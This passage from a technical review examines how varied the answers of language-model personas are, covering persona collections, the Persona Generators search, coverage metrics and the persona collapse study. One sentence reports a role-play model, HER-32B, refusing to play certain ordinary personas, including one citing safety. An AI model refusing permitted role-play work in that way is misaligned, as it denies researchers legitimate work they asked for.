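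| People | 2.51 | 4.91 | 3.03 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no persona | 2.77 | 5.73 | 2.87 | 1.89 | 0.57 |
| … coarse persona | 2.71 | 5.41 | 2.85 | 2.39 | 0.58 |
| … fine persona | 2.71 | 5.38 | 2.84 | 2.50 | 0.58 |
| … no persona, word limit | 2.57 | 5.16 | 3.08 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| … coarse persona, word limit | 2.51 | 5.06 | 3.09 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| … fine persona, word limit | 2.51 | 5.04 | 3.08 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
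| DeepSeek-V3, no persona | 2.36 | 5.50 | 3.15 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| … coarse persona | 2.30 | 5.01 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| … fine persona | 2.27 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| … no persona, word limit | 2.29 | 4.95 | 3.32 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| … coarse persona, word limit | 2.24 | 4.78 | 3.37 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| … fine persona, word limit | 2.20 | 4.71 | 3.38 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas raise lexical diversity, particularly in larger models, and that fine detail adds little. The second conclusion is well supported, because the coarse and fine rows are nearly the same everywhere, and DeepSeek's coarse and fine replies to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.79.

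The conclusion about model size is weaker, because it depends mostly on DeepSeek, whose replies became more varied on all four word-based measures. In Llama 70B, personas improved both compression ratios but increased self-repetition. Self-repetition also increased in the smaller Llama models, and their compression ratios improved more. Fine personas lowered the ratio by 0.12 in the 1B model and 0.14 in the 8B model, compared with 0.06 in the 70B model. DeepSeek comes from another developer, so something other than size could explain its result.

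A word limit alone lowered Llama 70B's compression ratio by 0.20, over three times the effect of a persona. For DeepSeek, the two effects were about equal.

The design may also understate the importance of personas, because every score pools replies to 100 different prompts. Pooling is reasonable for judging training data, which always covers many topics, but a measurement of a model's range of personas should score each prompt separately.

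### Diverse descriptions and diverse replies

One of the prompts asked for the best day trips near San Francisco. Llama 70B recommended Palm Springs, at the other end of California, whether it was given no persona, a PR manager persona, or the persona of a PR manager who works with influencers. The personas changed the framing (influencers love taking photos there) but not the recommendation. A diversity index would count three different conditions if computed over the prompts, but only one if computed over the recommendations.

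Ge and colleagues checked whether different descriptions lead to different output. They took pairs of personas with a known cosine similarity, had a model write a maths problem for each persona, and compared the problems. More similar personas got more similar problems, but even personas with a similarity of 0.9 mostly got problems with a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. Ge and colleagues took this as evidence that Persona Hub can keep synthetic data diverse at billion scale. But the problems became more alike when they all had to be about finance and probability, so part of the variety came from the topic. A maths problem also shows little of a persona's views or temperament.

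Moon and colleagues compared the spread of 14 sets of personas with the spread of the replies. The correlation was 0.55 for open-ended questions (90% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.81) and 0.40 for inventing uses for everyday objects (−0.19 to 0.78). More varied descriptions probably do produce more varied replies, but the relationship is too weak to use one as a measure of the other.

Adding detail to each description seems to be a poor way to get varied replies. Yao found that a single sentence naming an occupation provided most of the gain in opinion diversity on most models. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location made opinions less diverse on three of the seven models. Yao suggests that an occupation evokes a broad range of associations, while extra demographic details push the model towards stereotypes. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language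 Models Capture Human Personality?*, likewise report that as descriptions grew more complex, personas became more similar in both the models' internal representations and their behaviour.

DeepPersona's own tests show a similar gap. A judge model rated the uniqueness of its profiles at 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.86 for OpenCharacter, an earlier collection. Wang and colleagues also had both sets of personas answer questions from the World Values Survey and measured how far their answers were from real ones in six countries, using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. The average distance was 0.32 for DeepPersona and 0.37 for OpenCharacter. The survey comparison tests realism more than variety, but DeepPersona's large advantage in the uniqueness ratings shrank to a small one in the answers.

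Personas' replies can also be much more uniform than those of real people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared pairs of respondents matched on sex, age group, education and region. Two people chose the same pair of options 3.7% to 7.6% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two personas played by GPT-6-sol.

### Personas written by a language model

A language model that writes personas can pass its own tendencies on to them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* by varying how much of each persona a model wrote. The simplest personas contained only census data, such as age, sex, race and state. For the second kind, a model added facts such as income and occupation, chosen where possible from fixed categories. The third kind had free-text entries on topics such as politics and leisure, and the fourth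 kind were free-form biographies.

Li and colleagues used these personas to simulate the 2024 US presidential election, with Llama 3.1 70B both writing the personas and casting the votes. The census-only personas came closest to the real result. As the model wrote more of each persona, the simulated voters moved further left, until every state voted Democratic. Other models showed the same drift. Personas with more model-written text were also more likely to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers* and the humanities to science and engineering. The descriptions also became more positive, so the problem begins before the model answers any question.

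All three collections are exposed to this problem. In Persona Hub, the web pages supply variety, but a model decides who would read them and may choose the most obvious person. Nemotron-Personas takes demographics from census data, but a model writes the hobbies and ambitions. Even the demographics can be wrong in combination, since a collection can have the right share of women and the right share of nurses but the wrong share of women among nurses. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) audited the Korean set for such errors. DeepPersona takes demographics from tables, but a model then infers each person's values from them, an attitude to life from the values, and life stories and hobbies from those, so a stereotype at the first step could affect all the later ones.

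A narrow collection of personas can make a model look less diverse than it is. Using the same personas for every checkpoint reduces this problem, but the test will still miss changes in the model's ability to play characters that the collection lacks. If post-training left a model unable to play bitter or cruel people, a collection of cheerful professionals might give the same score before and after. One safeguard is to repeat the test with census-only personas and with human-written ones, and to check whether the checkpoints still rank in the same order.

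## Persona Generators and how far prompting can spread a model's answers

A fixed collection can only bring out the characters its makers included. The alternative is to search for persona prompts that push a model's answers as far apart as possible. *Persona Generators*, by Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes such a search. The revised version of May 2026 has different numbers from the first and adds a stronger baseline and a comparison with people.

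### Support coverage and density matching

Most researchers who simulate people try to match the density of a real population, so that if 5% of people hold a view, about 5% of the personas do too. Paglieri and colleagues aim for support coverage instead. The support of a distribution is everything that can occur, however rarely, so a population with full support coverage includes every possible combination of traits and opinions.

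Suppose one customer in a thousand reacts to a late delivery by threatening the courier. A random sample of 25 customers will almost always miss such a customer, and leaving them out barely affects how well the sample matches the population. But a developer testing a customer-service chatbot would want to include them, because unusual users can cause the worst failures.

Paglieri and colleagues argue that a researcher can later resample a set of personas with full support coverage to match a real population. This works for the traits on which the researcher measured coverage, but not necessarily for others. For example, a simulated angry customer might resemble real ones only in being angry.

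### How the search works

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 questionnaires, using four published psychological questionnaires as examples. Each has a setting, two or three axes on which people might differ, and statements to rate from 1 to 5. The settings range from programmers with AI assistants to Greek soldiers at Troy. One is set in 2035, when AI has taken over most office work. Its axes are how threatening and how promising people find this, and each axis has five statements.

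A persona generator is a program that takes the setting, the axes and a number N, and returns N persona descriptions. The first stage places each persona on every axis and writes a short sketch of it, taking the rest of the population into account so that the personas differ. In the second stage, Gemma 3 27B expands the sketches into full descriptions in parallel.

Gemma then plays each persona in Concordia, a software library for simulating social situations. To rate each statement, it generates answers to what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the persona is, and what such a person would do. The software averages the ratings for each axis, so a persona who finds AI very threatening and not very promising might end up at (4.6, 1.8).

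To improve the generator, Paglieri and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly edit a program and keeps the versions that score best. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the edits for 500 rounds, changing both the code and the prompts inside it. Each new version generated 25 personas per questionnaire, and the software scored their answers on six measures of spread. Ten groups of programs evolved separately, and each group kept the program that scored best on each measure. About every 100 rounds, the software replaced the programs in the worst groups with copies from the best groups.

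The search began with three programs. Two asked the language model to think of varied people, one in a single long sequence and the other in small batches. The third picked positions on the axes with a quasi-random sequence, which fills a space more evenly than random numbers do, and asked the model only to describe someone at each position. After the first replacement, only descendants of the third program remained. The successful generators therefore do not rely on the language model to make the people varied.

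### Six measures of spread

Let z₁ … z_N be the personas' points, and let x₁ … x_M be 10,000 points drawn at random from the space of possible scores.

- **Coverage** is the share of the random points that lie within a distance k of at least one persona: (1/M) Σⱼ 1[minᵢ ‖xⱼ − zᵢ‖ ≤ k], where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- **Convex hull volume** is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains every persona. With two axes, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.
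- **Largest empty region** is the greatest distance from any random point to its nearest persona: maxⱼ minᵢ ‖xⱼ − zᵢ‖. Smaller is better. The paper calls this dispersion, which is the word Moon and colleagues use for the smallest distance between two personas.
- **Minimum pairwise distance** is the distance between the two closest personas.
- **Mean pairwise distance** is the average distance over all pairs of personas.
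- **KL divergence** compares the personas with an evenly spread reference set. If the space is divided into cells, it is Σ_b p_b log(p_b / q_b), where p_b is the share of personas in cell b and q_b is the reference share. It is 0 when the two match.

The radius k depends on the population size N. To set it, the software generates 1,000 quasi-random populations of N points, finds the smallest radius at which each covers at least 99% of the space, and averages those radii. A coverage of 0.99 therefore means that the personas fill the space about as well as N evenly spread points would.

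The measures can disagree. In this example, three populations have four personas each, placed on two axes that run from 1 to 5. The radius k is √2, the smallest at which four points can cover the whole square. The KL divergence uses the square's four quarters as bins.

| | Four corners | Four moderates | Two opposite pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positions | (1,1), (1,5), (5,1), (5,5) | (2,2), (2,4), (4,2), (4,4) | (1,1) twice, (5,5) twice |
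| Coverage | 39% | 100% | 20% |
| Hull, as a share of the square | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Largest empty region | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Minimum distance | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean distance | 4.55 | 2.28 | 3.77 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The corners have the largest hull and the greatest distances, but no personas in the middle. The moderates have the best coverage, even though none holds an extreme view. The two pairs contain only two distinct personas, yet their mean distance is well above the four moderates'. Paglieri and colleagues optimised all six measures together because a search on a single measure could exploit weaknesses like these, for example by adding a few outliers to enlarge the hull.

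Coverage is also above zero even when all the personas are identical. Four identical personas at the centre of the square would cover 39% of it, the same as one persona at each corner. The minimum is lower with 25 personas, because k is smaller, but a low coverage score still overstates how varied the personas are.

### One model, five sets of prompts

Paglieri and colleagues compared the best evolved generator with four baselines on ten questionnaires held out of the search. Gemma 3 27B played every persona.

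| Source of the personas | What the prompt contains | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names only | A name, such as "John" | 0.44 |
| Concordia's generator | Formative memories from childhood onwards | 0.49 |
| Diversity prompting | Output of a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote to increase variety | 0.65 |
| Nemotron-Personas | Random entries from NVIDIA's collection | 0.73 |
| Best evolved generator | Descriptions of how the persona thinks and acts | 0.82 |

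The model is the same in every row, so the rise from 0.44 to 0.82 comes from the prompts. Someone who had tried only the first two sets would have concluded that Gemma can reach about half of the possible positions. A measured range is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, because a gap may only mean that none of the prompts elicited that answer. This also applies to 0.82, which is the best result that this search found. Random answering probably doesn't explain the wide range, because the average of five random ratings usually falls near the middle of the scale.

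Yao found a similar dependence on set-up in free-text opinions. Interviewing each persona over three rounds and putting five personas in a group discussion produced a similar spread of opinions, but about half the opinion clusters from each set-up were missing from the other, after correction for sampling noise. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect on the spread, as did raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0. A single sentence naming an occupation increased the spread about 2.5 times as much as the best of these simple methods.

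This complicates comparisons between checkpoints, because the same persona prompts may suit one checkpoint better than another. If coverage falls from 0.8 to 0.6 after post-training, the model may have lost some characters, or it may need different prompts to produce them. A fairer test would run a separate search for prompts for each checkpoint and compare the best results. That would take a lot of compute, since a full evaluation of one generator on the 40 training and validation questionnaires requires about 10,000 answers.

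The ranking of the methods is less certain than the overall effect of prompting, because the paper gives no error bars and ten questionnaires is a small sample. On the training questionnaires, diversity prompting had a coverage of 0.68, close to the evolved generator's 0.72, and its KL divergence was slightly better than the generator's. Diversity prompting was also well ahead of Nemotron-Personas (0.56) on the training questionnaires, but behind it on the test questionnaires. When Paglieri and colleagues increased the population from 25 to 100, Nemotron-Personas dropped from second place to last but one. One possible reason is that k shrinks as the population grows, so random draws that cluster in the middle leave more of the space uncovered.

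The size of the evolved generator's advantage also depends on the measure. On the test questionnaires, its hull volume was 50% larger than that of Nemotron-Personas (0.36 against 0.24), but its largest empty region was only 3% smaller (2.68 against 2.76).

### Personas that contain their own scores

The search maximised the same six measures that the paper reports, so high scores on them are expected. Paglieri and colleagues address this with the held-out questionnaires, on which the evolved generator still came first. These cover new topics, including Viking warriors and the Salem witch trials, so the generator can't simply have memorised the training topics. But Gemini wrote them in the same format as the training ones, and the generator still receives the names of the axes before it writes the personas.

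A high coverage score partly reflects Gemma's ability to turn a number stated in a persona's description into matching ratings, which is a much narrower skill than playing a character. One persona, Elias, is an electrician who has lost his job to automation. His description includes the sentence "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", and Gemma then rates statements about how threatening he finds AI. Another persona's description gives his trust in institutions as 0.977. One editing instruction in the search was to include opinions related to the axes, so that a questionnaire could measure them.

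Models respond especially strongly to this kind of information. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès gave two models the profiles of 14,000 real survey respondents. The profiles accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the respondents' own, measured relative to the variation in people's answers. The part of the profile closest in meaning to the question tended to influence the answer most. A persona description that states how fearful the character is will probably produce a clear answer about fear, even if the model captures little of the rest of the character.

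The comparison with Nemotron-Personas is also uneven. Its entries describe present-day Americans and were not written for any of these settings, while the evolved generator writes new personas for each one. Given that disadvantage, 0.73 is a strong result for Nemotron-Personas, and it shows that Gemma can spread its answers widely without axis scores in its prompt. A useful control would be to delete the axis names and numbers from the evolved personas and retest them, or to add questions on an axis that the generator was not given.

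Averaging also hides differences. Someone who fears for their own job but trusts society to adapt could rate the five threat statements 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1, with the statement about society adapting reverse-scored. Someone with no strong feelings would give five 3s. Both average 3, so the measures do not distinguish them on that axis.

The loss can be large when a survey covers many subjects. For answers to 15 attitude questions, Suchecki and Florès calculated a participation ratio (the effective number of dimensions along which answers vary) of 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. A test with two or three axes cannot detect such a difference. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) argues that a simulated population can match the human answers to every question even when its members give combinations of answers that no real respondent gave.

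### Comparison with human answers

A search for variety might also produce characters unlike any real person. One editing instruction called for personas with internal contradictions, such as an optimist with a tragic past, though real people can be like that too.

To check realism, Paglieri and colleagues compared the evolved personas' Big Five answers with people's. They found that 98% of the personas fell within the human range and that the personas covered 62.9% of the human distribution. They also report that the personas matched human trait distributions more closely than baselines grounded in demographic data did.

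The 98% figure is evidence against wildly unrealistic trait scores. It is weaker evidence that each persona is coherent, because a large human sample includes some very unusual people, and a persona with plausible trait scores can still contradict itself. The 62.9% figure shows that even personas designed to cover as much of the human distribution as possible missed more than a third of it.

That result may be more informative about simulating people than the 0.82, because the main test measures coverage against an evenly filled space. Real traits and opinions are often correlated, so some parts of that space may contain hardly anyone, and a model could become more realistic by losing coverage there. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by defining coverage through the nearest neighbours of real respondents.

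### Other models and open-ended tasks

When Paglieri and colleagues tried the method with other models, hull volume rose but coverage did not. This can happen when answers become more extreme without filling the space between them, as in the example with four corners. A generator tuned on one model's answers may therefore be a poor test of another model's full range.

Questionnaires record what a persona claims about itself, which may differ from how it behaves. Paglieri and colleagues therefore had 25 personas tell a joke to friends, and had pairs argue for ten steps after a car crash. They embedded the text and measured its similarity to each axis, such as a style of humour.

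The evolved personas were more varied than the baselines on both tasks. The baseline personas kept returning to the same jokes about skeletons and atoms, and stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. Some evolved personas argued until one demanded the police. However, the results were noisier than on the questionnaires, and generators from later in the search did not improve as steadily. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that variety in stated preferences may not correlate strongly with variety in behaviour.

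None of the scores measures whether a persona lasts. The software resets the persona's memory after each questionnaire statement, which keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones but also makes Gemma start again from the description each time. Coverage therefore measures how widely prompting spreads the answers. The arguments after the crash run for several turns, but the scores measure how much the personas differ from one another, so a persona that changed temperament halfway through could still add to the variety.

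*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) applies the same kind of search to whole conversations. Its personas are users who want help from a chatbot, and the software describes each conversation with 19 features, such as message length and how often the user pushes back. The coverage score combines two distances, from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one and from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one, so unrealistic users lower the score.

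| Source of the users | Retail customer service | General chatbot use | Coding help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default simulator | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Personas from one direct prompt | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Generator before the search | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Generator after the search | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Real people | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

For retail and general use, the search found prompts that close most of the gap between the range of simulated users and that of real ones, so the models can imitate more of that range than the first three rows would suggest. In the coding conversations, ordinary personas reduced coverage, so adding personas does not always make a simulation more representative. In the retail conversations, human judges took the evolved users for people 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the default simulator.

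These conversations are a harder test than isolated ratings because the simulated user has to respond to what the chatbot says. But the 19 features summarise each conversation as a whole, so a user who writes medium-length messages throughout can have the same average message length as one who starts with long messages and then switches to short ones.

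## Coverage against real people and the persona collapse study

A model's personas can spread across every part of a rating scale and still not resemble most real people, so a stricter test compares them with a sample of people. Xiao and colleagues did this and found that different assigned personas gave answers more alike than those of different people, a result they call persona collapse.

### The personas and the tasks

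The researchers built their profiles by sampling 2,000 combinations of 26 attributes and removing 856 that were incomplete or impossible, such as a five-year-old accountant. They kept unusual but possible profiles, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant, to test whether the models would preserve those combinations.

Eight post-trained models played each of the remaining 1,144 personas in three tasks. They rated the 44 statements of the BFI-44, judged 131 moral dilemmas on a five-point scale, and wrote three self-introductions. For the BFI-44, Xiao and colleagues had answers from 2,058 Americans in the public dataset Twin-2K-500. They had no human answers for the other two tasks, so they could only compare the models with one another on those.

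Each set of BFI-44 answers is a point in a space with 44 dimensions, one per statement. The personas form one cloud of points and the people another, and Xiao and colleagues used three measures to compare the clouds.

### Nearest-neighbour coverage

The coverage measure comes from Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, who designed it for image generators. It draws a sphere around each person that reaches as far as the k-th nearest other person. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one persona:

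Cov = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[ minᵢ ‖hⱼ − gᵢ‖ ≤ r_k(hⱼ) ]

Here h₁ … h_N are the people, the gᵢ are the personas, and r_k(hⱼ) is the radius of person j's sphere. Suppose four people score 1, 2, 4 and 5 on a single trait. With k = 1, every sphere has a radius of 1. Three personas who all score 3 cover the people at 2 and 4, so coverage is 50%. Two personas at 1.5 and 4.5 cover all four people.

An older measure, recall, draws the spheres around the generated items instead. Naeem and colleagues rejected it because a few scattered, unrealistic items have very large spheres, which can contain many real items.

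Even a perfect simulation would usually score below 1. Naeem and colleagues calculated the expected coverage when M new items come from the same population as the N originals:

E[Cov] = 1 − [(N−1)(N−2) … (N−k)] / [(M+N−1)(M+N−2) … (M+N−k)]

When everyone else is ranked by distance from one person, every ordering is equally likely. That person's sphere contains no newcomer only if the k closest all belong to the original sample, so the fraction is the chance that they all do.

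A fresh sample of 1,144 people, compared with the 2,058 people, has an expected coverage of 0.73 for k = 3, 0.89 for k = 5 and 0.99 for k = 10. Xiao and colleagues do not state their k, so it is unclear how far, if at all, a coverage of 0.80 falls short of a fresh human sample. The human score they list is 1.00, which any sample gets when compared with itself, because a person's nearest neighbour is never further away than the k-th nearest.

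### Clustering and dimension

Personas could reach many people while bunching into a few tight groups. The Hopkins statistic detects this. The software picks m personas x₁ … x_m and m random points z₁ … z_m from the region the personas occupy, and finds the distance d from each to the nearest other persona:

H = Σ d(z_t) / (Σ d(z_t) + Σ d(x_t))

If the personas are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and H is near 0.5. If they form clusters, most random points land in the gaps between them, which raises H. For example, H is 0.75 if the average distance to the nearest persona is 3 from a random point and 1 from another persona. Evenly spaced personas push H below 0.5. The human answers had an H of 0.57.

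The third measure is local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points differ. Its estimator comes from Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*. If r_ℓ is the distance from a point to its ℓ-th nearest neighbour, then

LID = −[ (1/(k−1)) Σ_{ℓ=1}^{k−1} log(r_ℓ / r_k) ]⁻¹

Doubling the radius of a neighbourhood doubles the number of points inside it if the points lie along a line, and quadruples it if they fill a plane. Distances to successive neighbours therefore grow more slowly in higher dimensions. If the five nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, as they might be along a line, the formula gives a dimension of 1.23. If the distances are the square roots of those numbers, as they might be in a plane, it gives 2.45. Both estimates are too high because k is small, but the second is twice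 the first, as it should be.

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the need for this measure with a diagram of a single line running through a cloud of points that represent people. The line passes through most of the human neighbourhoods, so its coverage is 0.89, but its points differ in only one way. In such a population, a persona's level of extraversion might determine how anxious, tidy and generous it is, whereas real people with the same extraversion differ on all three.

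### Results on the personality inventory

In the table below, "options used" is the order-2 effective number of answer options, averaged over the 44 statements. It can range from 1 to 5. The last four models are built for role-play.

| | Coverage | LID | Hopkins | Options used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 3.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 2.98 |
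| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 2.35 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 3.58 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 4.49 |

Qwen3-4B has the best coverage, 0.80, but its dimension of 7.3 is half the human value. Its personas come close to many real people but vary in fewer ways than people do.

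MiniMax-M2-Her has the opposite profile. Its personas are evenly scattered and differ from one another in more ways than real people do, so it looks like the most diverse model on two of the three measures. But its coverage is 0.06, so hardly any of its personas resemble a real respondent. Partly random answering would produce this pattern, because random ratings vary in many directions and use all the options but don't reflect the links between statements. For example, a person who agrees with "is talkative" usually disagrees with "tends to be quiet".

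CoSER-Llama-8B gave a rating of 3 to 83.7% of the statements and never used 2 or 4, so its personas are nearly indistinguishable.

The other models' personas form separate clusters. According to *chameleon limit*, a blog post by the study's first author, the persona prompt determines which cluster the answers fall in, but not where in the cluster. One possible reason is that each profile states a low, neutral or high level for each of the five traits, which makes 243 possible combinations. If a model used only those levels and ignored the other 21 attributes, its 1,144 personas would give at most 243 different sets of answers, apart from random variation. The dimensions of most models are also close to five, the number of traits. The study did not test profiles without the stated trait levels, so it can't show how much of the clustering they cause.

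Simulated political surveys show a similar loss of dimensions. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, on 52 attitude questions. One opinion predicted the others much better in the models' answers than in people's. Asking for variety does little to fix this. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested personas written by a model that was told to make them diverse. Compared with plain demographic personas, they weakened the links between opinions on different subjects by at most about 15%, and members of the same party became even more alike.

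### Fidelity and exaggerated traits

The models that follow their persona prompts most closely also exaggerate the differences between personas. Xiao and colleagues measured fidelity as the rank correlation ρ between a persona's assigned trait level and its score on that trait. They measured exaggeration with Cohen's d, the gap between the average scores of the high and low personas, divided by the standard deviation within those groups:

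d = (mean_high − mean_low) / s

| | Fidelity ρ | Trait gap d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| HER-32B | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Every model with a correlation above 0.9 has a gap (d) above 6. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so the group averages can differ by at most 4 points, and a d of 13.7 requires a standard deviation within the groups of no more than about 0.3 points. Two highly extraverted people played by Qwen3-32B get almost the same extraversion score, whatever their age, job or upbringing.

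Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with group differences in personality research, where d is usually between 0.1 and 0.5. That comparison is too harsh, because the groups in such research are not defined by the trait being measured. A fairer benchmark is the gap between people who score in the top and bottom thirds on a trait, which is a d of about 4.1 if the trait is normally distributed.

The high-fidelity models still exceed this benchmark by a wide margin, so they do exaggerate. But fidelity doesn't require exaggeration, since the rank correlation between people's scores and the third they fall in would be 0.94, as high as Qwen3-32B's. People's scores run continuously from low to high, while the models' scores have gaps between the three levels.

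Lower fidelity is no solution either. MiniMax-M2-Her has the smallest trait gap but also the worst coverage.

### Moral dilemmas and self-introductions

A model's ranking depends heavily on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, the narrowest model on personality, was the most varied on the moral dilemmas. It used an effective 4.27 of the five options there and had the highest dimension, 45.3. Qwen3-4B used an effective 1.20 options, and all its personas gave the same rating on 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

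However, CoSER-Llama-8B's variety may not come from its personas. A persona's politics explained only 0.2% to 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral ratings, and with four political categories and 1,144 personas, chance alone would produce about 0.3%. The prompt may partly explain this, because its instruction to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer" could suppress the persona's own views. Xiao and colleagues report repeated samples only for the self-introductions, so it is unclear how much of the variation in moral ratings comes from differences between personas and how much is noise.

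On average across the models, 89% of the self-introductions included the persona's gender, 86% country, 57% politics, 30% age and 23% social class. Xiao and colleagues counted keywords, so they would miss social class when a persona conveys it by describing a neighbourhood.

High consistency can come from a template. Qwen3-4B's introductions had the highest intra-class correlation, but 13.6% of them shared one opening formula. MiniMax-M2-Her often wrote a scene instead of an introduction, such as one in which a persona glances up from counting seedlings and remarks that his wife asks the same question. Its texts had the highest dimension of any model's but an intra-class correlation of only 0.17.

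HER-32B sometimes refused to play a persona. It rejected one accountant because having no education and being neurotic and disagreeable seemed incompatible with the job, and, citing safety, it declined to play someone with an intellectual disability. A diversity index computed only over completed replies would not reflect these missing personas.

### The effect of role-play training

In this study, training a model to play characters narrowed its range. CoSER-Llama-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on data about literary characters. After fine-tuning, coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, the effective number of options from 3.36 to 1.36, and fidelity from 0.92 to 0.80.

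The other comparison follows Qwen3-32B through supervised fine-tuning on personas and then reinforcement learning, which produced HER-32B. The study did not include HER-32B's intermediate checkpoint, so Xiao and colleagues trained a substitute, CoSER-Qwen-32B. Coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after fine-tuning and to 0.38 after reinforcement learning. The dimension fell from 5.1 to 4.6 and then rose to 6.8, so reinforcement learning made the personas vary in more ways but moved them further from real people.

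Two model families are not enough to establish a general rule. The effect of reinforcement learning is especially uncertain because HER-32B was not trained from the substitute checkpoint, and the two may differ in ways besides reinforcement learning. The drop in CoSER-Llama-8B may also partly occur because the model is worse at filling in questionnaires, since training on fiction gives it little practice with rating scales.

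### More personas and other models

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the gaps were due to a small sample by computing the measures for random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas. Samples of people quickly reached high coverage as they grew, while the models' coverage rose slowly and stayed far lower. By the formula of Naeem and colleagues with k = 5, a perfect simulation's coverage would rise from 0.11 with 50 personas to 0.88 with 1,100.

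They conclude that collapse is a property of the model, and that even a collection the size of Persona Hub would not fix it. The flat curve is good evidence that more profiles of the same kind would add little. Better prompts might still help, since the evolved prompts in *Persona Generators* produced a much wider range of answers from an unchanged model. The long attribute lists may also contribute to the collapse. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that richer descriptions reduced variety, including in simulated groups whose real counterparts disagree about politics, moral dilemmas or the look of websites.

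The human reference is entirely American, while the personas also come from countries such as India, Brazil and Nigeria. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate of collapse conservative, because a worldwide sample would be harder to cover. But the mismatch could also work against the models, because accurately played Nigerian personas might fall where few Americans are and so add nothing to coverage. One result suggests that the mismatch isn't the main cause of the collapse. When Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B profiles of the American respondents, its answers still split into separate clusters on a two-dimensional map.

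The study includes no base models, so it can't show whether the collapse began in pre-training or post-training. It also includes no leading proprietary models, and most of the models tested have between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Other work suggests that larger models have the same problem. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 full descriptions of real participants in a large collection of experiments. The model's answers varied less than people's on 94.7% of the outcomes, and the median ratio of the model's standard deviation to people's was 0.63. The model ran at temperature zero, which removes random variation that the human answers may contain.

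A model whose characters give a narrow range of answers may still predict a wider range when asked directly. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) tested this by predicting how a population would react to an event in two ways. It asked the model for the share of people who would choose each option, and it had many characters each make a choice and pooled the results. The pooled choices collapsed onto one option in 85% of cases, even on matters of taste such as food. With GLM-5.2, an average of 42% of the characters would have had to choose differently to match the direct estimate.

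### Personas of Amazon reviewers

Questionnaires measure how people describe themselves. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* tests preferences instead, using the reviews of about 268,000 Amazon customers. From these reviews, its authors trained an encoder that represents each customer's tastes as an embedding. The encoder uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every product a score s for a given customer and predicts choices from the difference:

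P(customer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

They then placed simulated customers in the same space, based on how the personas reacted to a set of test products. Some personas were invented freely, while others started from a real customer's history.

Using a real history reduced the distance between the simulated and real distributions about 30-fold, but these personas covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real customers' neighbourhoods. Within a group of similar customers, the personas had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for real people. The result held for two open models and four product categories.

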